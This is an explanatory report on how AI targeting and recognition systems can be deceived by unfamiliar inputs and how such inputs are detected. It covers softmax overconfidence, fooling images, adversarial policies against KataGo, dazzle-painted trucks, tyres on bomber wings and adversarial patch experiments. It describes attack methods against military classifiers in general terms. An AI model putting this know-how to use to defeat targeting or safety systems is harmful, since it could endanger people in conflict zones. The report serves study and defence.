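# Deceiving AI targeting systems with unfamiliar sensor inputs, and detecting such inputs

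## How an AI targeting system turns sensor data into a decision

An AI targeting system is software that searches sensor data for objects of military interest, assigns each object a class such as "tank" or "truck", and passes the result to a person or machine that can act on it. Engineers have worked on this idea for about fifty years under the name automatic target recognition. To train current systems, developers collect labelled images and adjust a neural network until its outputs match the labels. The trained network works well on images like those in the collection, but an adversary may be able to deceive it with an object, signal or viewing condition that the collection did not cover.

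Researchers call unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution (OOD). An OOD detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags those whose score crosses a threshold, so that a person can check them or the system can decline to answer. Deception and detection now matter in practice because the US military already uses AI-assisted targeting in war. Its main software for this, the Maven Smart System, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. That was ten times what was possible before Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

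### Following one truck through the system

Suppose a surveillance drone with a camera and a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) observes a military truck at the edge of a wood. The camera records a grid of brightness values, and the SAR forms an image by combining the echoes it collects along the drone's path. Some platforms also carry lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The later stages of the system receive only the numbers from these sensors, so the software cannot distinguish a truck from a dummy or a false echo that produces the same numbers.

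The object detector takes the image and outputs boxes, each with a score for how likely it is to contain something of interest. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classical radar version, which Lincoln Laboratory proposed in 1993. A fast first pass discards the parts of a large scene that plainly hold no target, a slower second pass separates real targets from natural clutter, and a classifier then identifies each target's type. Many camera systems now find and classify objects with a single network.

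Detection is still hard when the training data come from somewhere else. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of people and vehicles, including tanks, recorded at two European sites. The best model reached an average precision of 29.3%, where 100% means finding everything with no false detections. On small objects seen from the air, no model scored above 10% on a stricter version of the measure. Some of the lost points matter little in the field. For example, a model is marked down if its box leaves out a tank's barrel. But extra training on civilian drone footage raised one model's score on aerial images from 17.5% to 27.1%, and the study concludes that training on matching military data remains crucial.

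Next, the classifier receives the part of the image inside the box and returns a number for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest number becomes the label, and that number often serves as the system's confidence. These numbers do not necessarily depend on the vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) took MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these images still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Shaya also used a newer and larger dataset to train on simple scenes and test on cluttered ones. Accuracy was 22.8% on whole images and 30.8% when the network received only the vehicle, so the background had become misleading.

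A single frame shows where the truck is but not where it is going, so the tracker joins boxes from successive frames into a track that records one object's identity, position, speed and history. In the usual design, which *FusionSORT* (2025) calls tracking-by-detection, the tracker predicts where each known object should appear next, commonly by assuming constant velocity, and then matches new boxes to these predictions. Trackers commonly accept a match only within a region around the prediction, and this region widens as the estimate becomes less certain. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe the same rule for robots that match landmarks to a map, and warn that one wrong match can corrupt the entire estimate. The tracker can use predictions to continue a track through a few missed frames, but not to start one for a truck that the detector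 never boxed.

Sensor fusion combines evidence from several sensors into one judgement. Designers can merge the images before classification, as in *FDCT* (2025), whose network combines visible and infrared images of vehicles and ships and outperforms single-sensor classifiers on four test sets. They can also merge finished tracks, which fills gaps in detection more readily than it rejects false detections. In *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), when either the camera or the radar lost an object, the other sensor maintained the track, but an object that existed only in the radar data appeared as a person in the fused output.

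The decision is then based on the fused track, its label and its confidence. Someone has to set the minimum confidence for a detection to count, and that choice depends on the mission. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, notes that a system for selecting targets may need high precision, meaning few false targets among those it reports, even if that lowers recall, the share of real targets it finds. A surveillance system may instead need high recall, even if that lowers precision.

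Maven's software classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike packages in near real time, Air Force Times reported in March 2026. The Ukrainian drone companies interviewed for the same article all leave the final strike to a human operator. One reason for caution is that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024. Targeting errors can also start outside the sensors. On the first day of the Iran war, a missile killed at least 168 people at an elementary school in Minab, and former military officials blamed outdated, human-curated data about the site, not a failure of recognition.

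In a real system, the components don't wait for each other in sequence. They run at different speeds, and each uses the latest output available. In the small drone that Gammelli and colleagues use as an example, detection and tracking run about 30 times a second, route planning runs about 10 times, and the three-dimensional map updates about twice. A false detection can therefore influence the route before the map updates with data that contradicts it.

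### What counts as unfamiliar

The training distribution is the source of the examples a model learned from. An in-distribution input is of the kind this source produces, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from some other source. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines this using P(X, Y), the probability of meeting an input X together with its correct label Y. The data a system meets in use are in-distribution when P_train(X, Y) = P_use(X, Y), and OOD when the two differ. This definition compares whole sources of data. Nobody can tell for certain which source a single radar image came from, so an OOD detector has to infer it from how closely the image resembles the training data.

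The truck can be unfamiliar in two ways. It may be a known model in new paint or seen from a new angle. This is called covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but the correct label for a given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. The right answer is still on the classifier's list. Or the truck may be a model that was not in the training data, which is a case of semantic shift, and then every answer on the list is wrong. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent. Both occur when a system trained only on daytime images sees an unknown truck at night.

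Papers define "out-of-distribution" (OOD) differently, which affects what a test result means. *COOkeD* (2025) counts a known class with a changed appearance as in-distribution because a classifier ought to cope with it. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), who work largely at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, reply in effect in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* that such classifiers do not seem to exist yet. The broader definition, which counts both the repainted truck and the unknown truck as OOD, is safer for targeting.

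Inputs can also be more or less unfamiliar. *COOkeD* calls an input near-OOD when only its class is new, and far-OOD when the general look of the image has changed as well, which makes it easier to spot. A truck outside the classifier's list of classes, seen by the same radar at the usual angle, is near-OOD. To test far-OOD inputs, Rainey and colleagues trained four networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicles, then presented photographs of small objects, images of pure noise, and real radar images of two of the vehicles from a much steeper angle. Their OOD detector measured how far a network's internal representation of an input was from that of the nearest training example. It flagged every photograph and noise image, and between 82% and 96% of the steep-angle images, depending on the network.

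But networks sometimes classify unfamiliar images correctly. Across 50 networks that differed only in their random starting values, accuracy on the steep-angle images ranged from 10.5% to 95.6%, with a mean of 54%. The set had only 114 images, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the wide spread still matters.

### The Air Force test of 2021

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test in which experimental target recognition software failed after a change of viewpoint. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several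 missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%, so anyone who judged it by its output would have thought it reliable. No enemy had interfered with the test, and Simpson blamed the training data.

The story is now mostly of historical interest. Simpson's reported remarks do not include the number of trials. The sensor, the number of missiles and the angle all changed at once, so the test cannot show how much of the failure came from the angle.

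Shaya later tested the effect of changing only the depression angle (how steeply the radar looks down), using radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types at four angles. Every network was trained on 230 images of each type, whatever the mix of angles, and was then tested at an angle missing from its training images. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% at that same angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°; guessing would give 2.5%. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

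Another experiment is closer to military practice, where a reference library covers most vehicles from most angles but has some gaps. Shaya gave the networks images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle but showed them the other 10 only from 45° away. Accuracy on those 10 was 9%, down from 22% when no type had images at the test angle. The networks assigned 89.5% of the images of those 10 types to one of the 30 library types, compared with 75% for blind guessing. Shaya's explanation is that the networks had come to treat the look of the angle itself as a clue to the vehicle type. Accuracy on the 30 library types was 69%, so the system would have seemed competent to a user at that angle. The experiment recorded only the labels the networks chose, so it reproduces the Air Force program's errors more closely than its 90% confidence.

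### What an adversary may want, and know

An adversary can cause such failures on purpose. The truck's owner may want to hide it, so that the object detector draws no box around it or gives the box too low a score. This can also defeat an OOD detector that examines only the boxed parts of an image. An adversary may instead want the system to detect a truck where none exists, in which case the false object has to pass the detector and then persist long enough to form a track. Or the adversary may let the object be detected but try to have it mislabeled. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022) gives hypothetical cases in which an autonomous weapon mistakes friendly combat vehicles for enemy ones, or a system mistakes an explosive device for a rock.

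A deception can be less convincing if it only needs to waste the defender's effort. Each doubtful target uses up analyst time, sensor time or a munition, even if somebody eventually recognises the trick. Enough false targets can make the system unusable, because its operators stop believing it or switch it off. The US standards agency separates these outcomes into integrity violations, where the system produces the answers the adversary wants, and availability breakdowns, where users cannot get timely and reliable service (NIST, 2025).

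The adversary must also choose when to interfere. An evasion attack leaves the finished model alone and changes what it receives in use. This may require no hacking, as the National Academies observe, because changing the scene in front of the sensor is enough, such as by repainting a truck. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data or the model beforehand. Some attacks need both steps, with the adversary planting a pattern in the training data and later showing it to the deployed system to trigger the error. The distinction is less clear when the defender retrains a model on images from the battlefield, because those images include whatever the enemy chose to display.

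Altered inputs can be simple. A truck under a tarpaulin may be as unfamiliar to a model as an adversarial example, which is an input deliberately optimised to make the model err, often with changes too small for a person to notice.

How far an adversary can optimise a deception depends on what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its internals, including its structure, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker must work without this knowledge, perhaps by submitting inputs and observing the outputs. NIST also describes a range of grey-box attackers with partial knowledge, such as the structure but not the parameters. In 2023 the National Academies judged that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model were unlikely to be practical against fielded Air Force systems. They added that such attacks may still succeed by transfer, in which the adversary develops the deception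 on a more easily obtained model and then uses it on the real one.

An adaptive attacker knows that a defence such as an OOD detector is in use and designs the attack to defeat it as well. This knowledge can be much easier to get than a model's parameters, which a defender may keep secret for years, because an adversary can assume that some check for unfamiliar inputs exists and plan for it.

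## Why learned systems answer confidently on unfamiliar inputs

A deception is most useful to an adversary when the system's wrong answer is highly confident, because nobody has a reason to check it. The Air Force's experimental program made errors of this kind. They arise partly from how classifiers calculate confidence and partly from how a network's scores change as inputs move away from the training data. Researchers have found a similar weakness in systems that choose actions, including game-playing programs far stronger than any human.

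### Probabilities that must sum to one

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class on its list. A raw score can be any number, so most classifiers convert the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p_k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + ... + e^(s_K))

Here K is the number of classes, s_k is the raw score of class k, and e is about 2.718. Each class receives a share of the total, so the probabilities always sum to one.

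Suppose a classifier can label images only as trucks, cars or buses, and it gives an image raw scores of 9, 3 and 2. Softmax takes the exponentials of these scores, which are about 8,103, 20 and 7, so "truck" gets 8,103 out of 8,131, or about 99.7%. A plywood dummy or a combine harvester that produced the same scores would also be classified as a truck with 99.7% confidence, because softmax divides all the probability among the three classes, with no option for "none of these". The figure means only that a truck is far more likely than a car or a bus if the object is one of the three.

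Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, which is a possible warning sign. Only the differences between scores affect the result, so scores of 1, −5 and −6 give the same 99.7% as scores eight points higher. Low scores for every class might indicate that the image resembles none of them, which is why some OOD detectors use the raw scores instead. Multiplying the scores does change the result. Doubling the original 9, 3 and 2 to 18, 6 and 4 raises "truck" above 99.999%.

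Ordinary training does not correct this overconfidence. It adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct label on each training image, but it does not constrain the scores for other kinds of images. Those scores are a by-product of fitting the training data.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of networks gives one class a much higher score than the others when an input is far enough from the training data. Softmax then assigns that class nearly all the probability. Nearly equal scores would do less harm, because softmax would divide the probability almost evenly. These networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The proof has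 four steps.

1. At any given input, each ReLU is either passing its number on or outputting zero. As long as this pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies by constants and adds constants, so each raw score is a linear function of the input. The pattern changes at flat boundaries, which divide the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions.
2. Take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. The input then moves outwards along a straight ray. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and come back to it, and there are only finitely many regions, so beyond some value of α the ray stays in one region forever.
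3. In that last region, the raw score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where the weights v_k and the number a_k are constants. The class with the largest v_k · x takes the lead, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α.
4. Softmax turns this growing lead into a probability of 1 / (1 + Σ e^(c_j − αd_j)). The sum runs over the other classes, d_j is the positive rate at which class j falls behind, and c_j is a constant. Every term in the sum shrinks towards zero, so the confidence approaches 100%.

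The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with the usual kinds of pooling. It requires that no two classes have identical weights in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider almost certain after normal training. It holds for almost every direction, except where there are exact ties. It also requires that inputs can grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, such as a photograph of an unknown truck.

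The experiments in the same paper therefore matter more for targeting than the theorem. Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network that reads handwritten digits, and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on small colour images. After they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence.

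Networks can also be confident about ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things. One network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard photo collection, had an average confidence of 95% on new images of those classes and 76% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes. This difference helps only a little in detecting unfamiliar images, since a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted about 72% of the unfamiliar ones.

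Hein and colleagues then trained networks to assign equal probability to every class when given noise. This reduced confidence on noise to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, but confidence on the CIFAR-100 photographs, which show unfamiliar objects, stayed at 76%.

Some learned classifiers avoid this overconfidence. The same paper proves that a radial basis function network gives almost equal probabilities to all classes far from the training examples, because its scores fade with distance from them. A common correction for ReLU networks divides all the raw scores by a constant before softmax, but this only increases the distance at which the confidence becomes extreme.

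### Fooling images

The theorem does not establish how much room there is for overconfidence among valid images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had already searched for examples with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm kept the highest-scoring image so far for each class, randomly altered copies of it, and replaced it whenever a copy scored higher. It needed only the network's outputs.

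For a network that reads handwritten digits, the search produced images that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence, though no person would read them that way. AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs from the ImageNet collection in 1,000 classes, was a harder test. When the search changed pixels independently, the median confidence reached only 21.6%, though images for 45 classes exceeded 99%. When it evolved regular patterns with symmetry and repetition, the median rose to 88.1%.

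Many of these patterns contained part of the object, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier learns features that separate one class from another, and an image can have those features without looking like the whole object. The region of image space that a classifier assigns to a class may also be much larger than the part that contains training examples. An image far from that region's boundary gets high confidence even if nothing like it appeared in training.

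Some images also fooled networks they had not been evolved for. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved for another network, GoogLeNet. When the search used the averaged outputs of three networks with different designs, it still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

Newer image classifiers have the same problem as AlexNet. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiments on AlexNet and two later designs, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They also tried a simpler search that starts from a black image and keeps single-pixel changes that raise the confidence. With up to 50,000 queries per class, the median confidence was 97% for AlexNet, 98% for ResNet-50 and 99.6% for the vision transformer, with fewer than 4% of the pixels changed. The transformer was the easiest of the three to fool, even though the ReLU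 theorem does not cover it because its scores are not piecewise linear.

Adding the missing "none of these" class and filling it with fooling images has had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues tried this for 15 rounds with the digit network, and a new search succeeded each time. It worked better on AlexNet, where the median confidence of new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Gupta and colleagues found much less protection. Their pixel search still reached a median confidence of at least 97% on all three retrained networks when they allowed it three times as many queries. They retrained only the final layer, so their result probably understates what full retraining could do.

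These results show that a long enough search can find valid images that cause confident errors, but not how often an ordinary unfamiliar object will cause one. The CIFAR-100 result is better evidence of that frequency, because nobody had optimised those photographs to deceive the network.

### Opponents that create unfamiliar situations

A system that chooses actions over time has an additional problem, because its opponent influences what it encounters next. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues studied this in simulated contests between humanoid robots (*Adversarial Policies*, 2019). A policy is the rule a system uses to pick its actions, and an adversarial policy is one trained to make a particular victim perform badly.

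In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. The runner had learned by self-play, practising against earlier versions of its opponent over hundreds of millions of time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, without access to the policy's internals. The new blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner often fell over without any contact. The new blocker won 86% of contests, compared with 47% for a normal one.

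To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's observation of the blocker with a fixed, typical position. The runner then won 99% of contests against the adversarial blocker, although it did worse than before against a normal one. So the adversary had been winning almost entirely by affecting what the runner observed, rather than by physically obstructing it.

Unfamiliarity alone did not have this effect. Blockers that moved at random or did not move at all won less than 1% of these contests, though such opponents won 30% to 50% in a penalty-kick game. Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the victims' internal activity against a normal opponent. The activity was least typical against the adversary, but it was nearly as unusual against a random opponent. In a sumo contest, even some normal opponents produced activity as unusual as the random one did. An OOD detector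 based on this measure might have caught the attack, but it would also have raised false alarms about harmless opponents.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the retrained runner. This adversary won at least as often as the first had before the retraining, this time by tripping the runner.

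### The attacks on KataGo

The robots in these contests were not very capable, and a stronger system might have had fewer weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In the board game Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid, capture enemy groups by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board.

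KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning from a position and gives each possible move a probability. Before moving, the program also searches possible continuations, and researchers measure the amount of search in visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits per move, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

Researchers trained an adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but it could not access the network's weights. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It exploited a quirk of scoring by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer rules. When KataGo was given a simple rule against early passing, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

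Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary learned a different attack. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits. It won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where each move can take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary plays poorly in general, and human amateurs can beat it.

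In the games it lost this way, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. More search made its estimates of the decisive positions more accurate, but not reliably enough to prevent a loss.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting some of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. By May 2023, a new network using only 32 visits beat the original adversary in all 50 games. But after more training against the new networks, the adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against a network using 4,096 visits.

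In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly instead of combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might explain the weakness, because the network could have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that could fail on a large ring.

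The table gives the results of new attacks on each defended program, including the 47% that Wang and colleagues reported. More visits mean a stronger defender.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
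| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from a separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. All the other attacks in the table use rings. KataGo's developer also says this of the attacks on the nine-round program and the transformer, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. The transformer result suggests that convolution was not the main cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that meets only opponents like itself may never have to learn how to judge a ring.

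The defences made attacks harder. The separate adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, so defending against a known attack takes relatively little computing. But networks trained on some rings did not learn to handle close variants, although people find the rings about equally easy to defend against, whatever their size or the stones inside them. A targeting system trained on one kind of decoy could have the same trouble with a slightly different one, though the Go studies cannot establish that.

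A network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers has done better than a pure transformer, at least against the original cyclic attack. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated the two kinds of layer in a network trained on human games. They started games from 24 positions that already contained rings and let the original cyclic adversary play on. It won 23.9% of games against the mixed network and 70.4% against a similar convolutional network. Neither network had trained against the attack, so the improvement came from the design. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network, and KataGo had also looked safe against the original adversary before a retrained one succeeded.

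Newer work supports training against more varied opponents. In a fighting game studied in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), newly trained exploiters beat independently trained policies 96% of the time from one side of the screen and 91% from the other. Training a policy against a whole population of opponents helped reduce this weakness. But human players could still beat the policies they faced fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and then kicking low at the right moment.

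### How far a board game bears on sensing

The adversaries in these studies could influence their victims' inputs only through ordinary actions. The Go adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. A truck's owner can likewise change only the scene in front of the sensor. Gleave and colleagues make the same point about road traffic, where other drivers can affect a self-driving car's camera image only through physically possible actions.

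Wang and colleagues had much more access to the victim than a military adversary could normally expect. They could query an exact, unchanging copy of it as often as they liked, whereas an enemy might see a targeting system only through its effects on the battlefield. Training the cyclic adversary took about 2,200 days of computing on a single data-centre graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

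Without such access, the automated attack was much less effective. When Wang and colleagues ran the adversary unchanged against two other superhuman programs, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A human transferred the idea much more successfully. One member of the team, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from software. The same player also beat Leela Zero. This kind of transfer can work without a copy of the fielded system if that system shares a weakness with the one the attacker studied.

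The win rates in Go can't be used to estimate how often a decoy would fool a sensing system. A Go adversary has many moves in which to steer its victim, and each stone appears on the board exactly as intended. A passing drone may see a dummy vehicle only once, and the dummy has to work from whatever angle and in whatever weather the drone arrives.

In other respects, a Go program is easier to defend than a targeting system. The attacker has few legal moves, and both sides see the whole board. KataGo is also far better than people at its task, whereas Maven was less accurate than human analysts, according to the Pentagon's figures. If defences keep failing even in Go, there is little reason to expect higher average accuracy alone to protect a targeting system.

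Unlike KataGo, which has to move or pass on every turn, a targeting system can refer a doubtful object to a person. To do this in time, it needs some sign of doubt other than its own confidence. An alarm based on KataGo's estimate of its winning chances would often have gone off only one move before the capture.

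## Making a real target look unlike the training data

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks in bold black-and-white paint began to circulate on social media. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one with roughly straight zebra stripes and the other with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both extend over the wheels and tyres. At the time, Ukraine was increasing its drone attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front, and some of its drones, such as the US-made Hornet, use AI to help find targets.

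### Why stripes might work

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", because they no longer look like a classifier's training images. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, expects patterns missing from a drone's training data to affect its detector. A model has probably learned to recognize Russian trucks partly by their dark green paint and the "Z" symbol of the invasion. The stripes hide such features and add unfamiliar ones. If this lowers a truck's confidence score below the system's minimum, the drone may pass it by (Fast Company, 2026).

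The stripes are a covariate shift, which does not always cause an error, as Rainey and colleagues found with radar images from an unfamiliar angle. According to UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны*, some Ukrainian experts doubt that the stripes work at all, arguing that dazzle paint was designed for warships and optical rangefinders and that machine vision works on different principles. Their objection is a good reason not to rely on the naval precedent, but Humphreys's argument depends only on the trucks looking unfamiliar.

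No public data show whether striped trucks survive more often than plain ones. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, but a fair comparison would also require knowing how many trucks of each kind used the same roads and which drones were searching for them.

Even the original dazzle paint, which Britain introduced in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed, has a mixed record. Fast Company cites a British analysis from 1918 in which submarines attacked painted ships on 1.47% of sailings and unpainted ships on 1.12%. But among ships hit by torpedoes, 43% of the painted ones sank, compared with 54% of the unpainted ones.

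### Human observers and thermal cameras

The effect of the paint depends on whether a person or an AI is searching for targets. A Hornet operator reportedly selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then completes the attack by itself, so one person could supervise several drones. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, says that a human authorises every strike. If the AI fails to flag a striped truck, a busy operator might never look at it. But an operator who does look will find it more easily than a green truck, because the stripes stand out against the landscape.

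Thermal cameras form an image from heat, so they do not depend on visible colours. In *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 report republished by Modern Ghana, Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares expects the stripes to offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on thermal imaging. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute says much depends on how a drone combines its cameras and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

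### Retraining and repainting

Ukraine can respond by adding striped trucks to its training data. Humphreys expects this to take thousands of images, after which Russia could change the pattern and Ukraine would have to update its data again. The swirling design may already be such a change. Brave1 told RFE/RL that Russian forces continually test new camouflage and that Ukraine continually adapts, but gave no details. Dazzle paint has also appeared on Russian drones, presumably to confuse Ukrainian interceptors, according to an Economist article republished by Infobae.

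Developers may not have to wait for thousands of new photographs. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) explores using generated images to prepare detectors for camouflaged military vehicles. It uses only 24 real training images of each of 15 vehicle types. A developer could similarly add many kinds of stripes to existing pictures of trucks, but this would help only if the real paint resembled the generated stripes.

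Newdick suggests that a drone could learn to target the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag things that merely resemble it, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle. The risk is serious here because military and civilian vehicles share the roads where the drones look for targets.

### Tyres on aircraft wings

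Russia had already tried a similar tactic with aircraft. Around August 2023, images showed bombers at the Engels-2 air base with old tyres laid across their wings. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer vision models to recognise a plane from above. According to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, she also said that if it takes six months to adapt a model to the tyres, the adversary can put something else on the wings the next day. Moore wanted military users to be able to label new images and retrain models themselves.

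Moore gave no figures, and the tyres may also have been meant for a different kind of system. Some cruise missiles compare an infrared seeker's view with stored images of the target, which does not require a trained classifier. Unlike stripes, tyres might break up an aircraft's heat signature as well as its visible outline, as The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggests.

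The tyres did not keep drones away when Ukraine attacked several air bases in Operation Spider's Web in June 2025. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) describes drones landing on the radar domes of two A-50 surveillance aircraft, one of which had tyres on its wings. But human pilots guided the drones remotely, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Forces News' *Operation Spiderweb Tu-22 type bomber at Dyagilevo air base*. Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation* adds that AI took over when a drone lost its signal. The footage therefore provides little evidence about how well tyres work against AI alone.

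### Crude changes and optimised patches

Stripes and tyres are crude changes that people can make without knowing anything about the model. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern optimised against a particular model. The attacker typically inserts a pattern digitally into many images of the target, uses a computer to calculate how changing its colours would affect the detector's score, and repeatedly adjusts the pattern to lower that score. The pattern's size, angle and lighting are varied during this process so that it works in more than one picture.

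A patch also covers part of the vehicle and adds an unfamiliar object, so it can succeed for the same reasons as a crude change. A study has to compare the patch with a control of the same size to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of the object itself. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) made this comparison in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, using decals on vehicle roofs in simulated aerial images. Much of the decals' apparent success against object detectors came from having any object on the roof. The optimised patterns raised the success rate by no more than 2.6 percentage points over the control against any of four detectors. Some models that label every pixel instead of drawing boxes were more vulnerable.

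The attackers in this study had full access to only two models, one of them a detector. The other results depended on transfer between models. An attacker with access to the target model might gain more from optimisation. But the controls show that a successful patch test does not establish that the pattern itself caused the errors.

### RAND's patch experiments

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues assessed such attacks for the US Department of Defense in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report from the American research organisation RAND. The team imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable vehicle from US surveillance. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk than academic research implied, and that simpler methods were often cheaper and more effective.

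The researchers first tested how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a small network to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, then altered the pixels of test images. Accuracy fell from 73% to 8% when the attacker knew everything about the network, and to 18% when the attacker had neither the training data nor the correct network structure and had to develop the attack on a substitute network. Secrecy therefore helped only a little, though Zhang and colleagues note that CIFAR-10 is very uniform, which may have made the substitute unusually similar to the real network.

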